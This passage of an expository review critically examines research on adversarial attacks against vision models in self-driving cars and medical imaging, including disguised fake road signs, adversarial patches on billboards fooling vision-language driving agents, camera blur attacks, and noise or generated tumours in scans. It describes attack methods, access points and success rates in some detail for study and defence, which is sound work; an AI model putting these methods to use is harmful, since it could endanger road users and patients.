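All 30 combinations were attempts to hide a sign, which is harder than faking one. Lead author Ningfei Wang says in the UC Irvine press release that memorisation makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign, and a later experiment on two production cars supports this.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design pictures that a detector, but not a person, mistakes for a road sign. One design that passes for a STOP sign has a ghost in place of the word. An attacker can print such a picture as an advertisement, put it on the back of a van or wear it on a T-shirt, all without touching a real sign.

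The generator tends to write "STOP" on anything meant to look like a stop sign, which would reveal the attack. Ma and colleagues therefore used a loss with two parts. One rewards pictures that the detector, YOLO v5, classifies as the chosen sign, and the other rewards pictures that match a description of the disguise alone, such as the ghost. Designing one picture took 27 minutes on a single high-end graphics card.

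The researchers printed the pictures as 60 by 60 centimetre posters. One of the cars didn't recognise STOP signs, so they tested it with a fake 5 km/h limit sign. They tested another car with a fake "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters in front of the car or to one side, and drove past ten times in each arrangement. Between runs they moved the car away to clear its memory. The fake sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the runs.

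The team also filmed the posters outdoors with a camera like those on a self-driving test system and ran YOLO v5 on the video. The fake 5 km/h sign worked in at least 96.6% of frames by day and by night. The fake STOP sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. Even the night-time rate could be enough to fool a car that remembers the signs it detects, because the fake has to succeed only once.

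The disguise was imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the altered picture contained a real sign of the type in question, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. Many drivers would probably notice something odd about it, but they might not recognize it as an attack.

As with the knocked-over stop sign, an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could do something simpler and put up an ordinary copy of a 5 km/h sign, which the car is designed to recognise.

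The two production-car results, 6.67% and 97%, differ partly because the attackers had different goals. The methods also differ in age. In a digital test, SIB fooled YOLO v3, the model it was designed on, 98.6% of the time, but it fooled each of seven other detectors at most 20.4% of the time. The newer pictures, designed on YOLO v5, fooled other detectors between 42% and 100% of the time. Some of the failures on real cars may therefore be due to older attacks that transfer badly, and a newer hiding attack might do better.

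Ma and colleagues ran the poster test on only two commercial systems and two kinds of sign, in good weather. It isn't an independent check on the earlier study, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen took part in both. No other group seems to have repeated the 30 combinations or published a comparable test on production cars since. The effects on braking and steering also need separate tests, because what a display shows isn't the same as what the car does.

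Ma and colleagues compared three filters that check an image for suspicious patches before it reaches the detector. NutNet, the strongest, cut their attack's success rate to 44%, but with it switched on, the detector found only 4% of genuine signs. A more cautious filter, NAPGuard, let the detector find 97% of genuine signs but left the attack with a success rate of 83%. A carmaker who tested these filters only against attacks would choose NutNet, and the car would then miss nearly every genuine sign.

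## Does a fooled vision model make a vehicle drive dangerously?

Several steps lie between a self-driving car's camera and its brakes, and an error can shrink or grow at each of them.

### From the camera to the wheels

Many self-driving systems divide the work into modules:

1. Perception finds signs, vehicles and people in each camera frame.
2. Tracking links the detections of an object from frame to frame, so that one missed frame doesn't make the car forget a sign.
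3. Fusion combines the camera's findings with data from other sensors, such as LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.
4. Planning chooses a path and a speed.
5. Control turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

The order of the modules can vary, and end-to-end systems replace most of them with a neural network that maps sensor data directly to a planned path or driving commands. In either design, one mistake can lead to another. For example, if a car drifts towards the kerb, its cameras may record the road from an angle that was rare in the training data, and the system's next mistake may be worse.

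Planning can also magnify an error. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three path-predicting models on an Audi Q8 at three junctions. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its lane and up to ten nearby road users. Without an attack, the end of the predicted path was off by less than 10 centimetres. When the researchers changed each number by at most 0.05, the error rose to as much as 8 metres. They changed the numbers inside the software, which nobody can do directly from the roadside, and for safety the predictions never steered the car. The tests show how sensitive these planners are to small changes in their inputs, but not whether a sticker could cause such changes.

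### Hiding a stop sign from a moving car

Tracking can cancel out many errors. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on stop signs. (Ningfei Wang also led the later tests on four production cars.) The team filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then randomly deleted the same share of detections in a simulator, where tracking, planning and control software drove the car.

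They tried five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never passed the stop line, although the most successful attack hid the sign from its detector in 71.2% of frames.

A tracker typically starts to follow an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. Apollo, Baidu's open driving system, uses four detections and six misses. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses six given frames in a row is $0.096^6$, or less than one in a million.

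The 71.2% figure is also misleading because it averages over nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector never found even an unaltered sign. By the same calculation, an unaltered stop sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

What matters is whether the car detects the sign while it can still stop. At speed $v$ and with constant deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

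$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car braking at 6 m/s² from 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work best at distances where the car could see the sign and still stop for it. With these attacks, the car ran the sign in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector and speed, with an average of about 70%.

Even the original attacks depended on the car's settings. A car that brakes more gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, so it has to recognise the sign from further away, where hiding it is easier. One of the original attacks caused no violations with harder braking, but with the gentler braking it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open system.

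The team also tested a T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians. Collisions occurred in about 47% of runs on average with the original pattern and in 82% with the redesigned one. The results table gives no figure for a plain T-shirt, so it isn't clear how many of these collisions the pattern caused. Still, the stop-sign results don't justify concluding that tracking usually prevents dangerous driving.

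The random deletions probably made the attacks look weaker than they are, because real misses tend to come in long runs, and a tracker drops an object after a long run of misses.

### Three agents in a simulated town

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University attacked complete, unmodified driving programs, called agents. They used the open-source driving simulator CARLA and three agents from its public competition. They assumed the attacker knew everything about an agent's vision model but had no access to the agent's other parts. They computed patches for chosen places in a simulated town, inserted them into the scene while the simulator was running, and let each agent drive past.

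One kind of patch was meant to stop the car. The other was meant to steer it into the oncoming lane on a straight road, or to make it miss a right turn. The team doesn't give success rates as percentages, but the outcomes were clear:

| Agent | Stopping | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| TCP (2022) | Stopped in all 3 runs | Failed, but worked once the researchers switched off the agent's GPS rules |
| NEAT (2021) | Stopped | Failed, even with the GPS rules off |
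| Rails (2021) | Stopped | Not tested |

The steering patches fooled the vision models. TCP's network, for example, planned a left turn on the straight road, but the car didn't turn left. TCP and NEAT compare the planned path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two directions differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point instead. According to Wong and colleagues, this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

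NEAT's controller seems to have provided a second barrier. Both agents use PID control, which in its standard form calculates a command $u$ from the error $e$, here the gap between the planned direction and the current one:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and the constants $K$ set their weights. A weak or brief disturbance in the plan may therefore barely move the wheel. But the controller cannot detect a bad plan. With the GPS rules off, the researchers replaced the planned direction with a constant wrong one, and the car left its lane.

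Stopping attacks probably worked on all three agents because nothing in the agents counteracted them. The GPS rules check where the car is heading, and a car that stops in its lane is still heading the right way. The attacker also doesn't need to produce a particular steering angle over several seconds. A safety rule that overrides braking would be dangerous, since the car might have stopped for a child. An unexpected stop is usually less dangerous than a swerve into oncoming traffic, though on a fast road it could cause a rear-end collision.

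This was a small case study in one town, with two test locations, and the researchers report repeating only the TCP stopping test. They turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so unlike printed paper, it kept its colours in sunlight. The competition entries they reviewed date from 2019 to 2023. Later entries more often use LiDAR, which none of the three agents has.

### Crashing and freezing

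In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two newer agents that do have LiDAR. They altered only the camera images, using three simulated attacks. The first was blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The second was coloured stripes, which electromagnetic interference can cause. The third was faint digital changes that cause an object detector to register objects that aren't there.

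They used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $R$, by a penalty for each infraction:

$$\text{score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 on a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. With blur in every fourth frame, it finished the route but had three collisions and scored 18. That score is consistent with hitting two vehicles and one pedestrian, because 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18. With blur in every frame, it had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and scored 0.13.

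The ghost-object attack sometimes worked within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 steps per colour value. Transfuser had five collisions when the attack altered every frame. But the results are noisy, and the whole-number counts suggest that each setting was run only once. Under a weaker version of the attack, Transfuser scored 23.4 when every frame was altered but 1.1 when only every fourth frame was. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack than without one. The catastrophic results under constant blur are much more convincing than the ranking of the milder attacks.

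Low driving scores can also have different causes. Under severe interference in every frame, Transfuser scored 0.26, about as badly as with constant blur, but this time it had no infractions because it barely moved.

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into realistic images. The team adapted it to produce camera frames that look almost unchanged but disrupt the vision model. Their closed-loop test used SimLingo, a driving agent built on a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. SimLingo drove ten routes while the attacks altered one frame in ten.

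| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Average collisions | Runs in which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| One-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 42.33% | 14.97% | 2.7 | 70% |
| Colour changes (NCF) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Flow matching | 17.29% | 40.06% | 1.5 | 60% |

The colour changes were the worst attack by route completion alone, but the car didn't move. Of the three attacks, FGSM let the car get furthest and caused the most collisions, perhaps because a car that keeps moving has more chances to hit something.

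The flow-matching attack needs gradients from the vision model and a way to insert altered frames into the car's computer. Each frame takes about 6.7 seconds to generate, far too long to respond to live images. Zeng and colleagues suggest inserting frames only at critical moments or printing the patterns on roadside objects, but they didn't test printed patterns. They also describe agents with a similar network design as highly susceptible even when the attacker knows little else, though their transfer results are less clear. Images made for SimLingo succeeded against Transfuser 12.82% of the time, and images made for Transfuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.68% of the time.

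*Off the Rails* (2026) tests planners that generate several possible paths and choose the one with the best score. It uses NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates planned paths on recorded drives. On one recording, a physical-style patch raised the collision rate of a planner called DiffusionDrive from 16.7% to 33.3%. Those percentages could come from only 12 scenes, with collisions rising from two to four. Better evidence comes from a much larger set of recordings, where the share of plans that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

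In *Off the Rails*, a patch with a random texture also had a 100% "attack success rate" against one planner but did not change that planner's collision rate. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports collisions and includes a harmless patch for comparison.

### Cars that describe the road in words

Vision-language models can explain a driving decision in words, and some researchers hope these models will cope better with unusual situations. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) used patches to attack three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA. In one scene, the car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and the patch was an advertisement on a bus shelter. In the other, the car was on a motorway next to a concrete barrier, and the patch was on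 a billboard.

The attacker could query the models but not look inside them. With the patch in view, the models recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted, accelerating at the crossing or turning towards the barrier, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without it, they recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8% to 6.3%. The errors lasted six to eight frames in a row on average. If these are the frames the team sampled every half second, the errors lasted around three seconds, so averaging over a few frames wouldn't remove them.

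These are recommendations, and a recommendation to accelerate doesn't always end in a crash, because an emergency braking system that works independently of the language model might still stop the car. *PhysPatch* (2025) is further from actual driving. It tests patches on general-purpose models such as LLaVA and Llama, not on models built for driving, and uses 1,000 single pictures from driving scenes. Such a test can show that a model produces a bad recommendation for a picture, but not what happens as the car gets closer.

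### Do extra sensors remove the risk?

The agents in Sahu and colleagues' experiments crashed although their LiDAR was working normally. Transfuser combines camera and LiDAR data inside one network, so it has no separate LiDAR check that could override blurred camera images. LiDAR also can't fully replace a camera, since it normally can't detect whether a traffic light is red.

A simpler design would let each sensor report obstacles separately. Suppose attacks on the two sensors succeed independently, each 20% of the time, whether they aim to hide a real obstacle or create a false one. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding a real one requires fooling both sensors, which works 4% of the time, but creating a false one requires fooling only one, which works 36% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, hiding a real obstacle works 36% of the time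 and creating a false one works 4% of the time. Adding a sensor therefore makes one attack harder and may make the other easier. The attacks would not be independent if a single object were designed to fool both sensors, and Wong and colleagues cite earlier studies that built objects to evade LiDAR and fusion models.

The GPS rules protect TCP from some wrong turns because the attacker in that study can't alter the GPS signal. An attacker who could fake the signal might be able to use the same rules to steer the car. Such rules can also cause mistakes in ordinary driving.

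Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts what the network may do, and it generally lost less of its score under attack than Transfuser did. But even without an attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Stopping whenever anything looks odd would make a car hard to crash, but it would also make the car much less useful.

Another possibility is to detect the attack. Sahu and colleagues trained a small network to compare pictures from three cameras and two moments. It identified every attacked frame in their test and raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal ones. The test included only the three kinds of attack used in training, and none was designed to evade the detector. A car processing 20 frames a second would see 1,780 frames in a minute and a half, far too few to show that false alarms would be rare on the road. The team left the question of what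 the car should do after an alarm to future work.

### Simulation or road tests?

A simulator can repeat the same journey with and without an attack and let the car crash, so it is the only practical place to count most kinds of harm. But it leaves out many real-world conditions. In Wong and colleagues' tests, a stopping patch that hadn't been adjusted for the simulator's lighting had no effect. Since lighting alone can defeat a patch in the simulator where it was designed, a patch that succeeds there may not work on a real street. A patch's failure in simulation doesn't prove the car is safe either, because an attacker could adapt the patch to real light.

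Road tests include the real camera, weather and software, but safety limits what researchers can try. The Audi's predictions weren't connected to its steering, and the four production cars drove past the altered signs at 5 mph. Wang and colleagues combined filmed signs with a simulated car, which is a good compromise, though it would be better if the simulator replayed the real sequences of misses. Tests on a closed track could then check a sample of the simulated results, including the worst ones.

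### What a test of a driving claim should include

Apart from anything the law requires, a developer who says that a vision model makes a car safer under attack should specify and test at least the following:

| Part of the test | What to specify or measure |
|---|---|
| Attack surface | Which objects, signals and sensors the attacker can reach, including GPS and LiDAR; the size and position of any patch; what the attacker knows about the whole system |
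| Operating conditions | Speeds, braking strength, road types, traffic, light and weather; the exact software version |
| Harm in closed-loop tests | Collisions by type and impact speed, lane departures, missed stops and dangerous unnecessary stops, each reported separately |
| Adaptive attackers | Attacks designed for the complete system, including its tracker, GPS rules and any attack detector, and aimed at the distances where an error matters |
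| Fallback behaviour | What the car does after an alarm or a disagreement between sensors, how quickly it does it, and how often this happens without an attack |
| Comparison | The same journeys with no attack, with a harmless patch, and with an ordinary vision model in place of the robust one |

For each kind of harm, the main result should be the increase that the attack causes:

$$\Delta = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{attack}) - P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no attack}).$$

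This prevents a planner's ordinary collisions from counting as successful attacks. To prove that robust training helps, the developer has to show that $\Delta$ is smaller with the robust model than with the ordinary one, and that the robust model doesn't cause more accidents when nobody is attacking the car.

Papers on robust classifiers would need that last comparison most, and it is missing here. Wong and colleagues and Sahu and colleagues tested agents as their developers had released them, without testing adversarially trained versions. Their experiments show that attacks on vision can stop a simulated car or make it crash, but not that a model with a better CIFAR-10 score would have prevented these failures.

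## What would robustness mean for medical imaging?

Few strangers can access a patient's scan, whereas anyone can walk up to a road sign. The people best placed to alter a medical image are therefore often those who take it, store it or earn money from it.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known case for worrying about adversarial attacks in medicine. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might require a classifier to confirm from a photograph that each operation is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then add faint noise to photographs of harmless moles until the classifier labelled them as melanoma, a skin cancer.

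Other people would want different errors. A company testing a cancer drug could alter chest scans so that software measures tumours as smaller than they are. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier finds a certain disease could alter mildly positive images to avoid some payments. A saboteur might be content with any wrong diagnosis. An extortionist may not need to fool a model, since locking a hospital out of its archive is usually enough.

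A fraudster could also submit another patient's picture, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. But retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each picture with the patient's earlier ones. Adding faint noise to the patient's own picture leaves those distinctive features in place, so this comparison might not detect it. Finlayson and colleagues add that a careful fraudster would alter only borderline cases, where specialists disagree.

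### Who can reach the image?

Several people handle a medical image before anyone acts on it. The table is a rough outline, and a hospital would have to replace it with its own list of people and permissions.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Before capture | Patient, clinician | Marks on the skin, a pattern stuck to the camera lens |
| Scanner or camera | Operators, maintenance staff, anyone who tampers with its software | Every image it produces |
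| Hospital network | IT staff, intruders | Images on their way to the archive |
| Archive | Hospital staff, contractors, intruders | Stored images, including earlier ones kept for comparison |
| Submission to an insurer or regulator | The clinic or company sending the images | Any image, before it leaves |
| Model | The hospital or its software supplier | The input, the model or its answer |
| Clinician | The doctor who reads the image | The diagnosis itself |

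Physical attacks are possible on photographs of skin or eyes, but Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, consider them nearly impossible on MRI scans. Most attacks on scans would therefore have to change the digital file. The CIFAR-10 threat model also assumes digital changes, so in this respect it fits hospital imaging better than driving.

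Hospitals do have security weaknesses. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. It also notes that DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, dates from before cybersecurity was a concern. But a server that lets strangers copy images doesn't necessarily let them change any, and copies would mainly help an attacker train a substitute model.

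Someone who can change files may have easier options than fooling a classifier. An intruder who can edit the written report, for example, has little reason to compute noise that makes a classifier produce an incorrect report.

### Has anyone done it?

Calivá and colleagues write that adversarial attacks "are hardly found in real life", and that this is why medical imaging has made little use of ideas from robustness research. The incidents in the other two papers don't contradict them, because none involved someone altering a medical image to fool a classifier. Finlayson and colleagues describe false billing and needless surgery, and Bortsova and colleagues describe leaks and security breaches.

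This is only weak evidence that the threat is small. The 2018 scenarios assumed that insurers and regulators would come to rely on classifiers, and unnoticed attacks would not be recorded. But as long as a dishonest doctor can get paid by entering a false diagnostic code, attacking a model is extra work. The risk should grow if insurers make payment depend on a model's output, so that a false code is no longer enough.

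### How little noise it takes

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers to show that the attacks would work. The first was trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye, the second a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third melanoma in skin photographs. All three were ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and none had any defence. The table shows the share of images each classified correctly.

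| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, white-box attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, transfer attack | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, transfer attack | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row, a control, shows that covering part of a picture does some harm by itself, but far less than a patch designed to mislead. The same designed patch works on any image, so a doctor could in principle fix it to the lens without altering any image files. But the patch would be obvious to anyone who looked at the pictures.

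*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the white-box attacks on the same three tasks with less noise. At a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, PGD reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.43%. On chest X-rays, a budget of 0.3/255 cut accuracy from 93.99% to 0.56%.

Researchers have given two reasons why medical models may be easier to fool than models for everyday photographs. The first is that biological tissue has rich textures, which can draw a network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease. The second, which they consider more important, is that developers use very large networks for fairly simple tasks. When the researchers plotted the loss around individual images, it rose much more steeply for medical images than for ordinary photographs, so a small change to a medical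 image could more easily cause an error.

The steep loss is better evidence than the paper's comparison of perturbation budgets. Attacks on ordinary photographs often need more than 8/255, according to the paper, but that figure is for attacks that aim at one chosen wrong class. The paper's main medical models had two classes, so an attack had only one wrong class to aim for. If any wrong class will do, 8/255 is enough to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network every time, and a smaller budget might be too.

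Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks were easy to detect. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish attacked images from normal ones using the network's internal values. They measured each detector's performance by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One type of detector had an AUC of at least 0.98 against all four attacks on all three tasks.

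None of the attacks tried to evade detection, which was also true in the CIFAR-10 tests of the frequency detector. Ma and colleagues suggest that attackers could do better by altering the diseased area itself, which would make the internal values look more normal.

### What the attacker has to know

Bortsova and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat to medical systems. In their tests, the attacker could change only the input image and could not query the target model. They limited the noise to 1% of the intensity range, a level at which it was still subtle. The targets were classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They reported AUCs, which measure how well a diagnostic model's scores separate ill from healthy cases.

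The first question was whether the starting weights of both networks matter. Developers often start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and an attacker can download the same one. All the targets in this table were pre-trained.

| Substitute model | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
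| Different architecture, not pre-trained | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.00 means that practically every diseased eye got a lower score than every healthy one. An attacker who correctly guessed the target model's architecture and whether it was pre-trained could therefore reverse the diagnoses without seeing the model. When both guesses were wrong, an attack with the same budget barely affected the eye model. Pre-training made less difference for chest X-rays, and for lymph nodes, attacks transferred more easily between two networks trained from scratch than between two pre-trained ones.

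The team also tested the effect of training data by splitting each dataset in two, with no patient in both halves, and training the target on one half and the substitute on the other. This made attacks substantially weaker on all three tasks when the two networks had the same architecture. Earlier medical studies had trained both networks on the same images, so their transfer results, including those of Finlayson and colleagues, may exaggerate what an outsider could do.

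Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to rely only on standard networks and public data, and not to disclose their designs. But pre-training raised the eye model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.94, so a hospital that gave it up would get worse diagnoses in everyday use to guard against an attack that may never happen. Keeping the design secret also makes it harder for other researchers to check a medical product.

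A newer attack requires less knowledge. Many developers in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, now build on foundation models, large networks pre-trained on huge collections of microscope slides. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They adjusted the pattern to make one model's internal description of each altered image differ as much as possible from its description of the original.

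The pattern cut the accuracy of a classifier built on that model from 97.37% to 12.27%, close to random guessing among the nine tissue types. It also worked on six models that were not used to design it. Accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% on one of them and from 96.42% to 48.69% on another. Someone who tampered just once with a slide scanner's software might be able to add such a pattern to every image without looking at any of them.

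The effect was much smaller on whole slides, which contain many small pictures. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, a model that answers written questions about a slide, with a pattern designed for its own image encoder. Its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. On one important question, whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues say the damage accumulates across the slide, but an overall loss of about five percentage points suggests much of it doesn't affect the model's answers.

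Blurring the images removed most of the effect of the original pattern. It also removed fine detail that pathologists need, and a pattern designed to account for the blur still worked.

### Adding and removing tumours

All these attacks leave the visible disease unchanged. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, instead trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. They then gave the altered images to a cancer classifier trained on data from the same medical centre.

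The classifier had correctly identified 44 images with cancer, and it classified 42 of them as negative after the generator removed the cancer. It had correctly classified 319 images without cancer as negative, and it classified 209 of them as positive after the generator added cancer. Overall, the generator's changes reversed the classification of 69.1% of these images. This average mostly reflects the inserted tumours, because there were many more normal images. The rate was 95.5% for removed tumours, where the patient might go untreated.

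Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at a mixture of real and altered mammograms and said which were which. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, each shown with the difference between the two. After this training, two specialists recognised more of the altered images, two did about as well as before, and the least experienced one fell from 44% to 27%.

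Half the images in this test were fake, which made the task far easier than it would be in a hospital. The best specialist recognised 71% of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 6% of the real images. Given 10,000 mammograms with one fake among them, she would probably catch the fake but also reject about 600 real ones.

A more robust classifier wouldn't help if someone has removed a tumour from an image, because "no cancer" is then the correct answer for the image, though it is wrong for the patient. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore changes that don't affect the correct answer, and removing the tumour does affect it. The hospital needs to detect that the file has been changed.

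Zhou and colleagues expect doctors to catch ordinary adversarial noise more easily, because the model's answer won't match what they can see. That protection depends on a doctor reading each image independently of the model, but some products already work without a doctor. US regulators authorised the first such diagnostic system, for diabetic eye disease, in April 2018.

### How the images differ from CIFAR-10

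A full-size mammogram in Zhou's collection has up to 4,096 by 3,328 pixels, or about 13.6 million values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Each 16-bit value can take 65,536 levels of grey instead of 256. A budget of 8/255 would let an attacker change every pixel by up to 2,056 of those levels.

The number of levels also determines whether very faint noise remains after an image is saved. At 0.3/255, the smallest budget mentioned above, an attacker can change each value in an 8-bit image by at most 0.3 of a step, so rounding restores the original when the image is saved as an 8-bit file. In a 16-bit file the same change is about 77 steps, so it remains. An attack that succeeds in a researcher's software may therefore be impossible at a hospital that uses 8-bit files, even if it is easy at one that uses 16-bit files.

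Lesions can be tiny. In these mammograms a pixel covers 0.07 millimetres, so a calcium deposit one millimetre across is about 14 pixels wide. If a developer shrinks the longer side of the image to 224 pixels, the size Ma and colleagues used for their images, the deposit becomes narrower than one pixel. A model tested on the shrunken image might resist every attack and still be useless for finding such deposits.

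CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional. The knee scans that Calivá and colleagues used have about 36 slices each. An attacker can spread changes over all the slices and so has more values to alter. But a radiologist scrolls through the slices, so a tumour that appears in one and is missing from the next would look suspicious.

Disease is also much rarer than any CIFAR-10 class. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, a study in which radiologists read 720 mammogram examinations, 62 of the 1,440 breasts had a malignant tumour. A program that always answered "no cancer" would be correct for 95.7% of them. Similarly, the chest X-ray model that Ma and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 93.99% but a reported AUC of only 0.61, not far above guessing. We can learn little from a fall in accuracy under attack until we know which patients the model got wrong.

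### Does adversarial training help?

Robustness helps against the noise that developers train for. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, then tested them on 249 patients from a hospital in Aachen. They compared a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. The table gives the AUCs for three strengths of PGD attack.

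| Network | Unaltered | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Adversarial training lowered the convolutional network's AUC by 0.006 on unaltered images and more than doubled it under the strong attack. On a harder task, classifying stomach cancers, it lowered the AUC on unaltered images by 0.028 and raised the AUC under the strong attack from 0.000 to 0.595, which is much better but still too low for useful diagnosis.

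Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers because they are more robust without special training. Their results support this for ordinary networks, but the abstract's phrase "orders of magnitude" is too strong, since PGD fooled the ordinary convolutional network on three to seven times as many images as the ordinary transformer. But for kidney cancer, the adversarially trained convolutional network did better than either transformer under every attack in the table.

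Even the strong attack had a budget of only 0.0015. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in such software, that is about a twentieth of the CIFAR-10 budget. When the team tried a budget of 0.1, PGD fooled the adversarially trained convolutional network on 72% of images, up from 7%, and the adversarially trained transformer on 61%, up from 4%. In the team's own test, observers began to notice the noise only at about 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for the convolutional network. An attacker could therefore have used a much stronger attack before observers noticed the noise.

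The 2026 noise pattern is another reason not to rely on transformers for security, because most of the foundation models it worked against are transformers. It changed colour values by up to 20/255, more than 50 times the strong budget in the kidney test. The two results are compatible, since a network can resist very faint noise and still fail against stronger noise.

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) includes a benchmark of adversarially trained diagnosis models, which developers can use to compare defences instead of relying on CIFAR-10 scores.

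### What a loss of accuracy could cost

A small loss on unaltered images matters more in screening, where most people are healthy. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 0.5% are ill, and a robust model has a specificity 5.9 percentage points lower than the ordinary one. The number of extra false alarms is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.995 \times 0.059 \approx 5{,}870.$$

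The 5.9 points are roughly how far the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary one in clean accuracy. A medical model might lose a different amount, and the added errors might not fall on healthy people. The kidney and stomach results can't replace the figure, because we can't work out from a change in AUC how specificity changes at the threshold a clinic uses.

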